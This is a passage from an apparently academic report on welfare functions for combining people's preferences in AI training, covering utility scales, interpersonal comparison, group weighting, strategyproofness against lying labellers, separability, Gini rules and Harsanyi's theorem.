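The Kolm-Pollak function handles a change of zero point better, but only when everyone's utilities shift by the same amount. Adding b to one person's utilities multiplies that person's term by e^(−κb). With κ = 0.2 and b = 10, the person's weight falls to about 14 percent of its original value. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use this function to combine individual reward models and cite its tolerance of shifts as one of its advantages. They also link it to a method in which people assign a probability to each possible answer instead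 of picking one. That link requires everyone's rewards to have a common lower bound, which is again an assumption about where the zeros are.

Zhong and colleagues stipulate the zero point by adding a constant, C_0, to every party's rewards. The rest of each reward is a weighted sum of features. Their limits on the weights and features, B and L, keep this sum between −BL and BL, so any C_0 above BL makes all rewards positive. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so no preference data could be evidence for or against a particular value. Different values may select different policies, so the guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

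The constant C_0 is in practice a second inequality-aversion parameter, because under Nash welfare it changes a person's weight from 1/u to 1/(u + C_0). With no constant, a person at u = 1 has 9 times the weight of a person at u = 9. With C_0 = 10 the ratio is about 1.7, and with C_0 = 100 it is about 1.08, which is close to the equal weighting of a plain sum. Two developers could therefore both report using alpha = 1 and still differ enormously in how much priority they give the worse-off.

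### Giving everyone the same range

A common remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Adding up the results is called *relative utilitarianism*. In AI training, *APPA* (2026), a method for combining the preferences of several groups, also uses group rewards between 0 and 1. The stated reason is that this keeps the combined reward bounded, which suits the training algorithm. But a shared range doesn't show that a reward of 0.5 is equally good for each group.

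Rescaling cancels both the arbitrary constant and the arbitrary unit. But it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, so someone who barely cares which response they get counts as much as someone for whom the choice is urgent. Rescaling also gives each person's worst option a utility of exactly 0. When alpha is 1 or more, this lets everyone veto their least favourite response, however mild the dislike, as long as some response is nobody's worst.

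The result also depends on which options set each person's range. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to social choice for engineers, gives an example with costs, where lower is better. Two people face costs of (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z. Each person's costs span a range of 2, so x and y tie after rescaling. If only z changes, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, the rescaled totals become 4/3 for x and 5/3 for y, and x wins even though the costs of x and y are the same as before. In a language model, a single response that one group detests could stretch that group's range and so reduce its influence on every other choice.

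Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend this dependence. They keep strong versions of Arrow's requirements of rationality, unanimity and impartiality, and relax one of two restrictions on information. The first is Arrow's condition that preferences about options outside the menu are irrelevant. The second, which Arrow assumed without stating, is that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest. They relax each only for options that extend somebody's range, by being better or worse for that person than everything else under consideration. If there are at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, each approach leads to exactly one rule. Relaxing the first restriction gives relative utilitarianism with ranges set by all possible alternatives, and relaxing the second gives relative utilitarianism with ranges set by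 the menu.

They use a case from the economist David Pearce to show why outside options might matter. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each, and a fifth dies of a terrible illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's preferences are rescaled using a menu of only x and y, x wins by 4 points to 1. Rescaling by a menu of two options always amounts to a majority vote. If the menu also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

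The choice of range also affects ordinary policy questions. In another example from Peitler and Schlag, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices give students a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250, where surplus is the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond what they pay. The single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, a higher total. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would get if the firm sold at cost. Moving from separate prices to the single price lowers the students' share from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. On this measure, separate prices are better if the groups are equally large.

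Using all possible alternatives makes the ranking stable, but someone has to decide what counts as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise an earlier proposal for letting a planner justify almost any decision by handpicking the reference outcomes. Their own rule seems open to a milder form of this criticism. The price example would give a different result if the best possible case were something other than a sale at cost, and nobody knows what the best and worst possible responses are for a chatbot that can produce any text.

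### Other ways to build a common scale

Developers can equalise the variance of people's rewards instead of the range. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does this for two bonus rewards in language-model training. Within each batch of responses, it subtracts the mean of each bonus and divides by the standard deviation, so that neither dominates because its raw numbers are larger. The two bonuses are parts of a single reward, not different people's preferences, but the same calculation would work for different people's rewards.

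Standardising rewards would favour people with narrow concerns. Suppose one person likes half of all responses and is indifferent among the rest, and another likes only 1 response in 100. After standardisation, the gap between a liked response and any other is 2 for the first person and about 10 for the second. Scaling both people's rewards to the same range would make the gaps equal. People with rare concerns may deserve extra weight, but it's hard to see why the standard deviation should determine how much. Standardised rewards also average zero, so some are negative unless they are all equal, and the isoelastic function can't use negative rewards without another added constant.

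A third approach, the *Nash bargaining solution*, multiplies together each person's gain over a benchmark. Subtracting the benchmark cancels the arbitrary constant, and multiplying the gains makes the units irrelevant. Its choice therefore stays the same under all four changes in the table, as long as the benchmark is rescaled along with everything else. The first version of *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Zhong and colleagues, used this approach. Its benchmark was each party's reward for its least favourite response to the prompt, and it mentioned the reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training, as an alternative.

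This works only for alpha = 1, since every other isoelastic rule still needs a common unit once the zero is set. The benchmark also affects who benefits. If both people would get 0 without an agreement, (4, 4) beats (9, 1) because the product of the gains is 16 rather than 9. If the first person would already get 3, the gains are (1, 4) for the first option and (6, 1) for the second, so (9, 1) wins with a product of 6 rather than 4. People whom the old model served well therefore get more from the new one. That may be reasonable in a negotiation, where they could walk away, but an inequality-averse developer presumably wants the opposite. The method also has to exclude policies that leave anyone below the benchmark, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

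With anchored rating scales, people would rate each response instead of choosing between two. The points on the scale have fixed descriptions, say 0 for "no help at all" and 10 for "completely solved my problem". If everyone values one anchor equally, it fixes the zero, and a second such anchor fixes the unit. Aouad and colleagues effectively assume one such anchor, an "outside option" worth 0 to every user, and get the unit by assuming equal noise.

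The weakness is that the same words can describe very different stakes. Completely solving a problem is worth more to someone with a medical emergency than to someone stuck on a crossword. People may also exaggerate. Survey scores for life satisfaction raise similar doubts about comparability.

### The dispute over comparing people

Each remedy stipulates how one person's gain compares with another's. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no evidence could show such a stipulation to be correct. He thought neither people's choices nor their statements could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same income. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had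 no sympathy for this view, but he did not think science could refute it. He considered it an ethical principle to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction.

Supporters of relative utilitarianism could therefore defend it by saying that the 0-to-1 range was never meant to measure anything and simply gives each person an equal say. But this defence doesn't help with inequality aversion, because giving priority to the worse-off requires knowing who they are, and we can't learn that from giving everyone an equal say.

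John Harsanyi thought comparisons between people's preferences could have a factual basis. He used *extended preferences*, which are preferences between living one person's life, with that person's tastes, and living another's. For example, I might prefer being a keen hiker in the mountains to being a keen sailor in the same place, even though I enjoy neither activity. Harsanyi argued that people's tastes differ because of their biology and upbringing. If the description of each life includes those causes, he thought, the same psychological laws should lead everyone to the same extended preferences, which would provide a common scale.

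The philosopher John Broome objected that something that causes a preference isn't necessarily something the preference is about. Someone raised to value achievement and someone raised to value comfort can agree completely on how upbringing shapes people and still disagree about which life is better. If so, each judge puts people's preferences on a different common scale, and we still have to aggregate the judges' conflicting views. I think this objection refutes the claim that everyone's extended preferences must coincide, though many of them may still overlap.

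Amartya Sen, from 1970, and Kevin Roberts, in 1980, studied which rules could be used with each degree of comparability. A rule's ranking should not change when we change a meaningless feature of the scales. Hall and colleagues summarise the results for rules that respect unanimity, vary continuously with utilities, and rank two options using only people's utilities for those two.

| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
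|---|---|
| Nothing | Dictatorship, or the product of gains if the rule may also use a benchmark |
| Differences in utility, but not levels | A weighted sum |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Maximin, given symmetry and a requirement to favour the worse-off |
| Both levels and differences | The average, adjusted for how utilities spread around it |

Standard preference data fit the second row at best, because each person's zero is arbitrary and differences are comparable across people only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. This explains why Shirali and colleagues found that only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. If the noise isn't equal, the data fit the first row.

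Most of the isoelastic family is missing from the table because even the last row allows us to add the same constant to everyone's utilities, which can reverse an isoelastic ranking. These functions therefore need a zero with a real meaning, such as a life or an outcome that is neither good nor bad for the person. Kolm-Pollak is also missing because its parameter kappa depends on the size of the unit of utility.

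Hall and colleagues recommend first deciding how far people's preferences can be compared, then choosing among the rules that this allows. Their example is a grid operator who must limit the output of several solar producers. An operator who knows what each lost unit of power costs each producer can minimise the total cost (alpha = 0). One who doesn't know can maximise the product of the producers' gains relative to a complete shutdown, which is Nash welfare (alpha = 1). Learning the costs would move the operator from the second rule to the first without changing their view of inequality, so using Nash welfare is not always a sign of inequality aversion.

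Comparability can also be partial. Sen suggested allowing a range of possible exchange rates between people's units and accepting only the rankings that hold throughout that range. In the running example, suppose the second person's unit is worth between half and twice the first person's. Under the plain sum, (4, 4) ranks higher only if the second person's unit is worth more than about 1.67 times the first's, so the ranking changes within the range and neither option can be accepted as better. At alpha = 2, (4, 4) ranks higher for any exchange rate below 5.4, so its ranking holds throughout the range. Rough comparisons are therefore sometimes enough, at least when the zero point is secure.

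### Preferences over outputs and people's welfare

A common scale would still be of limited use if it didn't measure how well people's lives go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the preferences developers collect are often poor evidence of this. They distinguish among preferences about one's own welfare, judgments about what is best overall, and the answers a training method happens to elicit. For example, if most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that would be some evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that the model should do it.

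Developers often ask annotators which response is more helpful or less harmful, so the annotators' answers are judgments about how well a response meets a standard rather than personal preferences. If most annotators fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, their average rating is a poor measure of the harm to the people stereotyped. An inequality-averse welfare function applied to these ratings would give the most weight to the annotator who gave the lowest rating, who may not be the person worst affected.

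Preferences also adapt to circumstances, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. People who have learned to expect little may be satisfied with poor service. An inequality-averse rule could then classify them as well-off and give them less weight, which defeats its purpose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. They accept some comparisons between people. For example, they agree that if someone avoids a little inconvenience by refusing to wear a mask and makes another person severely ill, the illness should count for more. But they argue that such a judgment needs an ethical justification, which utility theory alone can't provide.

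Defenders of aggregation can accept much of this and change what they measure. They could ask people how a response affected them, recruit people whom the system's mistakes would hurt, and keep judgments about standards separate from reports of personal benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat elicited preferences as information about what we care about, and they allow that a prioritarian or egalitarian procedure may sometimes be the best way to use that information. This reply supports using the welfare functions, but it doesn't justify applying them to ordinary chatbot ratings.

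The alternatives also need comparisons between people. For harmful content, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the option of giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, but finding that person requires a common scale for objections. Negotiated standards face a similar problem when they must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, because whether a rejection is reasonable depends partly on how much others would lose. Still, people can agree on a rule without agreeing on how much each person gains or loses. Separate AI systems for separate groups would also require fewer comparisons, although a system that serves one group can still harm another.

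## Symmetry and additive separability

The isoelastic family treats everyone alike and sums one term per person. *Symmetry*, or anonymity, means that swapping two people's utilities leaves social welfare unchanged, so (9, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 9). *Additive separability* means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on how its options rank. Both conditions leave open whose utilities to include, and in AI training that decision can matter more than the value of alpha.

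### Parties and people

Suppose 90 people belong to one party and 10 to another. Response A gives each member of the large party a utility of 4 and each member of the small party a utility of 1, while response B gives everyone 3. Developers could give each person a term in the welfare function, or give each party a single term based on its average utility.

| Rule | Higher-ranked response, one term per person | Higher-ranked response, one term per party |
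|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (alpha = 0) | A, by 370 to 300 | B, by 6 to 5 |
| Nash welfare (alpha = 1) | A | B |
| Alpha = 2 | A | B |
| Maximin limit | B | B |

With one term per person, A ranks higher until alpha exceeds about 2.15. With one term per party, B ranks higher even under the plain sum, because 10 people share one term and 90 share the other, which gives each member of the small party nine times the influence of a member of the large one. The two methods agree in the maximin limit, where only the lowest utility matters, however many people have it.

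Zhong and colleagues apply their welfare functions to parties and assume that someone else has already decided what the parties are, how much weight each gets and which preferences are admissible. Those decisions can change the result. If the large party split into nine groups of ten people, with the same preferences as before, the party-based sum would be 37 to 30 in favour of A. When developers find groups by clustering annotators' answers, the number of clusters they choose can also change the result.

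Hall and colleagues mention weights that reflect how many people each participant represents. Weights of 90 and 10 would restore equal treatment of people here, but only because everyone within a party has the same utility. If half of the large party had a utility of 7 and the other half had 1, the party's average would still be 4, so its single term would stay the same even though 45 of its members were as badly off as anyone in the small party.

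Giving groups of different sizes equal terms in the welfare function can be reasonable, for example to protect a small linguistic community that would otherwise lose every decision. But this is a choice to favour the community's members, and symmetry between people can't justify it.

### Annotators and the people affected

A rule that gives every annotator one term may still treat the people affected by the system unequally. Suppose 90 percent of annotators are under 40 but only half of the people affected are. Developers can correct for this by giving each older annotator nine times the weight of a younger one. This departs from symmetry among annotators to restore it among the people affected. It works only if the older annotators are typical of older people.

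Weighting can't help people who are missing from the data. If only landlords rate the letters a chatbot writes to tenants, an inequality-averse rule will protect the least satisfied landlord rather than the worst-off tenant.

The boundary of who counts is unclear even when developers try to include everyone. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for AI systems that covers all the humans they affect, but acknowledges that it may be hard to determine who counts as human. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) limits its survey to humans but notes that social evaluation could also consider animals' interests.

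### Deliberate extra weight

Hall and colleagues consider symmetry natural when everyone has equal standing, but not when some people have a prior claim, such as an ownership share, an access right or a priority level. With such claims, the isoelastic function becomes Σ w_i u_i^(1−α)/(1−α), where w_i is person i's weight.

A person's weight is fixed, whereas the effect of alpha depends on how well off the person is. In the running example, any weights that make the plain sum rank (4, 4) above (9, 1) also make it rank (1, 9) above (4, 4), so it favours the second person even when that person is already better off. An unweighted rule with alpha above 0.5 ranks (4, 4) above both (9, 1) and (1, 9).

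Weights therefore suit claims to priority that don't depend on how well off someone is. For example, the developers of a medical assistant might give patients more weight than administrators. If developers give a group extra weight because its members are usually badly off, they should check whether alpha already gives those members enough priority. In the running example at alpha = 1, doubling the weight of the worse-off person's group would raise that person's weight from nine times the other person's to eighteen times. Developers can also favour a group at an earlier stage by collecting more comparisons from its members.

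### Malicious preferences and costly tastes

Symmetry also ignores what a preference is about. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, note that nothing in the usual framework for welfare functions excludes malevolent preferences. Suppose a response mocks someone, lowering their utility from 10 to 2, and nine people with a utility of 1 each gain 0.2 from reading it. The response lowers the sum of utilities, since the gains total 1.8 and the loss is 8. But it raises Nash welfare, the product of utilities, by a factor of 1.2^9 × 0.2, or about 1.03. Inequality aversion gives badly off people extra weight even if they want to hurt someone.

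Harsanyi, who was a utilitarian, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Excluding these preferences still treats people alike, but it means treating some preferences differently from others, and someone has to decide which to exclude.

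A different problem arises when some users need more resources than others to reach the same utility. For example, a system might divide 10 minutes of computing time between two users. The first gets 1 unit of utility per minute. The second wants exhaustive answers and gets a quarter of a unit per minute.

| Alpha | Minutes for the second user | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 1 | 5 | (5, 1.25) |
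| 2 | 6.7 | (3.3, 1.7) |
| no upper limit | 8 | (2, 2) |

The more averse the rule is to inequality, the more time the demanding user receives. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used cases like this to argue against making people equal in welfare. He imagined people who cultivate a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and thought they should bear the cost themselves. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people who could not have avoided an expensive taste may deserve compensation.

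A disability can lower a user's utility by the same amount as a cultivated taste, and the welfare function then gives the same result in both cases. Most people would presumably be more willing to give the second user extra time if a disability, rather than a cultivated taste, made short answers useless to them. Developers who think the difference matters have to record why someone's utility is low, or adjust the utilities before combining them.

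### Gaining by appearing badly off

People who know how a system combines preferences may misreport theirs. Under the plain sum, they gain influence by exaggerating how much they have at stake. In the running example, the second person can get (4, 4) by claiming that it is worth 7 to them instead of 4, which raises its total from 8 to 11, above the other option's 10.

Inequality-averse rules also reward people for appearing badly off. Nash welfare ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), but the first person can reverse this by claiming a utility of 1 instead of 4 for the first option and 6 instead of 9 for the second. The products of the two people's utilities are then 4 and 6, so the second option wins. The first person still claims a difference of 5 between the options, but a loss of 5 counts for more when the person losing it seems to have less.

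Ordinary pairwise comparisons can't convey this lie because it leaves the difference unchanged. The lie becomes possible when developers learn utility levels from surveys, or infer them from assumptions about how rewards depend on features of a response.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Labellers can answer comparisons as if their weights were different. A training method is *strategyproof* if answering honestly is every labeller's best strategy, whatever the others do. A simple example shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximise the worst-off labeller's utility, is not strategyproof.

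| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 1, claimed utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 2, true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If both labellers are honest, the method selects A, because its minimum is 1/2 and B's is 3/8. But labeller 1 can pretend to dislike a feature of A that they don't care about. A's apparent minimum then falls to 0, and the method selects B. Labeller 1 gains, but labeller 2, who is honest, drops to 3/8, which lowers the true minimum that the method was designed to raise. The lie would be hard to detect, because under the Bradley-Terry model labeller 1 only has to choose B over A 68 percent of the time instead of 56 percent, and answer other comparisons consistently with the invented dislike.

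A single labeller telling the same lie can also badly distort the result of maximising the plain sum. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, all labellers but one value the first response, and the second has a prominent feature that nobody cares about. The remaining labeller claims to care only about that feature. The method that Zhong and colleagues propose for maximising the sum then selects the second response, although it is worth almost nothing to anyone. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume honest feedback.

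Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that protects against lying) can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of labellers. The proof builds on Gibbard's theorem, under which dictatorship is one of the few strategyproof procedures. Suppose one response is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, while another is worth almost 1 to everyone. The dictator picks the first, so total utility is 1 instead of almost k. The theorem concerns average utility, but an inequality-averse rule would rate this outcome even lower, since everyone except the dictator gets nothing.

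Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates the weight each labeller gives to a feature and uses the median, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If three labellers have weights of 2, 3 and 7, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the third labeller claims 700. A small incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imperfect, but the bound on it roughly halves when each labeller provides four times as many comparisons.

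But a median also ignores sincere intensity. If 90 people give a feature a weight of 1 and 10 people give it −20, the median is 1 but the average is −1.1. The method would then promote a feature that does more harm than good, and the harm would fall on the 10 people with the most at stake. Its guarantee of nearly optimal average utility relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows, which need not happen when preferences are this lopsided. I think this is a serious drawback for an inequality-averse developer, because using the median to block false claims of hardship also blocks true ones.

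This kind of manipulation has already happened. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to train Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations, to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to how extreme and how numerous the pranksters' messages were. A system that weights every message equally treats people unequally, since one determined user can send thousands. Paid annotators probably have less reason to manipulate a system than organised groups of users do.

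### The axiom behind the sum

In Blackorby and Bossert's version of the separability axiom, if some people each have the same utility in both options, the ranking of the options must not depend on those people's utility levels. For example, if (4, 4, 5) ranks above (9, 1, 5), then (4, 4, 100) must rank above (9, 1, 100).

Maximin violates this axiom. It ranks (4, 4, 5) above (9, 1, 5), but (4, 4, 0) and (9, 1, 0) tie because the third person is worst off in both. Leximin, which breaks such ties, satisfies it.

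Debreu in 1960 and the economist W. M. Gorman in 1968 proved that, for three or more people, separability allows a continuous, increasing ranking to be represented by a sum, Σ g_i(u_i). Symmetry only makes g the same for everyone. The main step in the proof is to measure changes in other people's utility against changes in one person's.

1. Choose a fixed improvement for the third person, say from a utility of 1 to 2.
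2. Start the first person at some utility x_0 and find the higher utility x_1 that makes the move from x_0 to x_1 exactly as good as the third person's improvement. Repeat from x_1 to find x_2, and so on. The second person has nothing at stake in these comparisons, so the marks are the same whatever that person's utility is.
3. Mark the second person's scale in the same way. By the same reasoning, these marks don't depend on the first person's utility.
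4. One step up for the first person is as good as the third person's improvement, and so is one step up for the second person. The two steps are therefore equally good, wherever on the two scales they start. Outcomes for these two people must then rank by their total number of steps, which is a sum with one term per person.
5. A smaller improvement in step 1 gives finer marks, and continuity fills the gaps between them.

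Under Nash welfare, doubling the third person's utility is exactly as good as doubling the first person's. If x_0 = 1, the marks fall at 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the number of steps to each mark is the base-2 logarithm of the utility there. Under the plain sum, the marks are evenly spaced.

With only two people, there is no third person to measure with. Blackorby and Bossert point out that the axiom then follows from the principle that a gain to one person is an improvement if the other loses nothing. A rule that doubles the lower utility and adds the higher one satisfies the axiom but is not a sum of separate terms, one for each person.

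The argument also requires comparing all combinations of utilities, including some that no real choice could produce. The philosopher John Broome cautions in *The Separability Theorems* (2017) that the published proofs rely on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

The theorem does not determine g, so it supports no particular value of alpha. Harsanyi had defended utilitarianism partly by appealing to separability. Blackorby and colleagues showed that separability leads only to a sum of transformed utilities, where the transformation can be any continuous, increasing function. To get the plain sum, they also had to require that rankings stay the same under any common change in the zero and unit of utility. They considered this requirement arbitrary if utilities are fully comparable. *From separability to unweighted sum* (Ng, 2000) argues for utilitarianism by combining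 separability with an additional axiom about individuals.

### What separability saves

Separability greatly reduces what a system needs to know. Suppose a chatbot with a million users faces a choice between two options that affects only twelve of them. A separable rule needs 24 utilities, two for each of the twelve, while a rule that depends on people's ranks also needs to know where these twelve stand among the million. Two systems that serve separate groups can also maximise their own sums without exchanging information, provided that neither affects the other's users. (Whether moments within a life can drop out in the same way is a different question.)

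Heitzig and Potham adopt the axiom explicitly. Their proposed AI system would maximise a measure of human power, meaning people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. The system's objective at each moment is based on the sum over all humans of −1/X, where X is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably achieve. The term −1/X is the isoelastic function with alpha = 2. They chose a sum partly because a system can estimate it by sampling people instead of evaluating everyone.

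Alpha = 2 was chosen partly to protect people's last remaining choices. Reducing someone from two options to one lowers the sum by 1/2, and giving another person who already has two options any number of additional ones never raises it by more than 1/2. But gains to several people can together outweigh the loss. If two people each go from two options to five, the sum rises by 0.6.

The saving depends on knowing whom a choice affects, which can be hard to determine. For example, helping one applicant write a better cover letter lowers the chances of other applicants the system never interacts with.

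### Whether relative position matters

Egalitarians who value equality itself have reason to reject the separability axiom. In *Inequality* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin analyses inequality in terms of the complaints of people who are worse off than others through no fault of their own. In his account, the size of a complaint depends on how far the person falls behind. Someone whose utility is the same under every option can still affect which option is better, because other people's complaints depend partly on how well off that person is.

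*Generalised Gini rules* express a similar idea mathematically. They sort utilities from lowest to highest, multiply each by a weight that decreases along the list, and add the results. Pardeshi and colleagues, who use these rules in their 2026 work on allocating resources, credit the economist John Weymark with formalising them in 1981. If the running example had a third person, the weights could be 3 for the worst-off person, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best-off.

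| Third person's utility in both options | Gini score with (9, 1) | Gini score with (4, 4) | Product with (9, 1) | Product with (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 31 | 30 | 90 | 160 |

The Gini rule ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) when the third person has 1, but ranks (9, 1) higher when the third person has 10. The ranking switches when the third person has 8. Nash welfare ranks (4, 4) higher in both cases. Every other isoelastic rule also gives the same ranking in both cases, and which pair it ranks higher still depends on whether alpha is above or below 0.5.

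The reversal makes sense from an egalitarian point of view. With three people, this Gini score equals twice the total utility minus the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. Moving the first two people from (9, 1) to (4, 4) lowers twice the total by 4, whatever the third person has. If the third person has 1, the gap shrinks from 8 to 3, so the score rises by 1. If the third person has 10, the gap shrinks only from 9 to 6 because the first person has fallen far behind the third, so the score falls by 1.

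Defenders of separability often reply with Parfit's levelling down objection, which is a strong argument against using a measure of inequality as the objective. Hall and colleagues compare costs of (1, 2) with costs of (3, 3), where lower is better. The Gini index is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so minimising it would select the second, which is worse for both people.

The objection has much less force against generalised Gini rules. If every weight is positive, lowering anyone's utility always lowers the score, so the rule never recommends levelling down. Blackorby and Bossert endorse the political theorist Robert Goodin's condition that one alternative can be better than another only if it is better for someone, since otherwise society might make "empty gestures". Gini rules with positive weights also satisfy this condition.

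Temkin accepts the remaining claim, that levelling down is better in *one respect*. He argues that the objection wrongly assumes that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For example, it may be bad in one respect for the wicked to fare better than saints, even if changing this would benefit nobody. People who don't share that intuition will probably stay with the priority view.

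So levelling down does not settle the choice between isoelastic and Gini rules. The practical argument for separability seems stronger to me for narrow decisions, such as how a chatbot answers a few people's question. Under a Gini rule, developers would have to decide whether to include the third person in the table in the comparison, and their decision could reverse the ranking. The argument is weaker for a system that helps to set taxes or distribute housing across a whole society. Such a system affects nearly everyone, so separability does little to reduce the information needed, and people may care a lot about their relative position.

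### When people already dislike inequality

A person's own preferences may include a dislike of inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a widely used model of this in 1999. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, apply it to the problem of dividing goods. With a and b in place of the original Greek letters, to avoid confusion with this report's alpha, person i's overall preference is

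v_i = u_i − a_i D_i − b_i A_i.

Here u_i is person i's utility from their own share. D_i is the total amount by which i falls behind better-off people, divided by n − 1, the number of other people. A_i is the total amount by which i is ahead of worse-off people, also divided by n − 1. People usually mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so a_i is at least as large as b_i.

Adding up these preferences produces an inequality-averse rule. If everyone has the same a and b, and a + b = 1/2, the sum of v for three people ranks outcomes as the Gini rule with weights 3, 2 and 1 does. A utilitarian who counts people's dislike of inequality can therefore make the same choices as an egalitarian who counts only each person's own share. Changing two people's shares can also affect a third person whose share stays the same, because that person's v depends on the gaps between them and the others.

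Applying a concave function to v adds a second layer of inequality aversion. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 for both people in the running example. The outcome (9, 1) then gives overall preferences of (8.6, 0.2), while (4, 4) is unchanged. The alpha above which the isoelastic rule favours (4, 4) falls from 0.5 to about 0.15. At alpha = 0.3, a developer would therefore favour (9, 1) when applying the rule to people's own shares, but (4, 4) when applying it to their overall preferences. If a is 0.2 instead, the worse-off person's figure becomes −0.6, and the isoelastic function can't be applied without adding a constant.

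Whether this counts the same thing twice depends on why people dislike inequality. If living among richer neighbours makes someone miserable, the misery is part of how well their life goes, so a prioritarian can include it in the person's utility and still give extra weight to the badly off. But if people simply believe that equal outcomes are fairer, v contains their moral view, and a positive alpha chosen for the same reason counts that view again. Some of the dislike of having less than others may also be envy, which Harsanyi would have left out.

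Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe avoid the second layer by adding up the v_i without a concave function. They ask participants separately about their own shares and their attitudes to inequality, so that participants' views shape the objective. They prove that the resulting loss in the ordinary sum of utilities grows at most in proportion to how inequality-averse people are, regardless of how many people take part. A single participant can lose much more, and the worst-case loss grows with the number of participants.

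Another solution is to apply the isoelastic function to u_i alone and let alpha express the whole concern about inequality. Either way, developers need to separate what people want for themselves from what they think is fair. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot responses probably reflect little inequality aversion, since annotators rarely see how anyone else fares. The risk is greater when people compare tax policies or ways of sharing a budget, because someone may pick the even split out of either personal interest or moral belief.

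## Decisions under risk and the case for the plain sum

In the choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4), each option has a certain result, but most real choices are gambles. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from a few premises about how people and societies should treat gambles. His theorem is the strongest formal argument against any alpha above 0. Mongin and Pivato (2016) credit Harsanyi's 1955 paper and an earlier one from 1953 with opening up the study of social welfare under uncertainty, which work such as Arrow's had left out.

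### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.
2. Society's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
3. Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society ranks them equally. If someone prefers one gamble and nobody prefers the other, society ranks the preferred gamble higher.

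The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps. They also require *independence*. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. An outcome has a utility of 5 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between outcomes with utilities of 9 and 1. Preferences over gambles determine the whole scale in this way, except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary.

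Mongin (1994) states the conclusion in one line. Society's utility must have the form

W = a_1 u_1 + … + a_n u_n + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant. The reasoning takes four steps.

1. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. The social value of a gamble therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
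2. Take two gambles and toss a fair coin to decide which one to play. Each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two gambles offer. Society also follows expected utility theory, so the social value is halfway too.
3. The same holds for any other odds. Moving some fraction of the way from one list of utilities to another always moves social value by the same fraction, so the function has no curvature. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.
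4. Unanimous indifference alone would allow zero or negative weights. Respect for unanimous preference rules them out.

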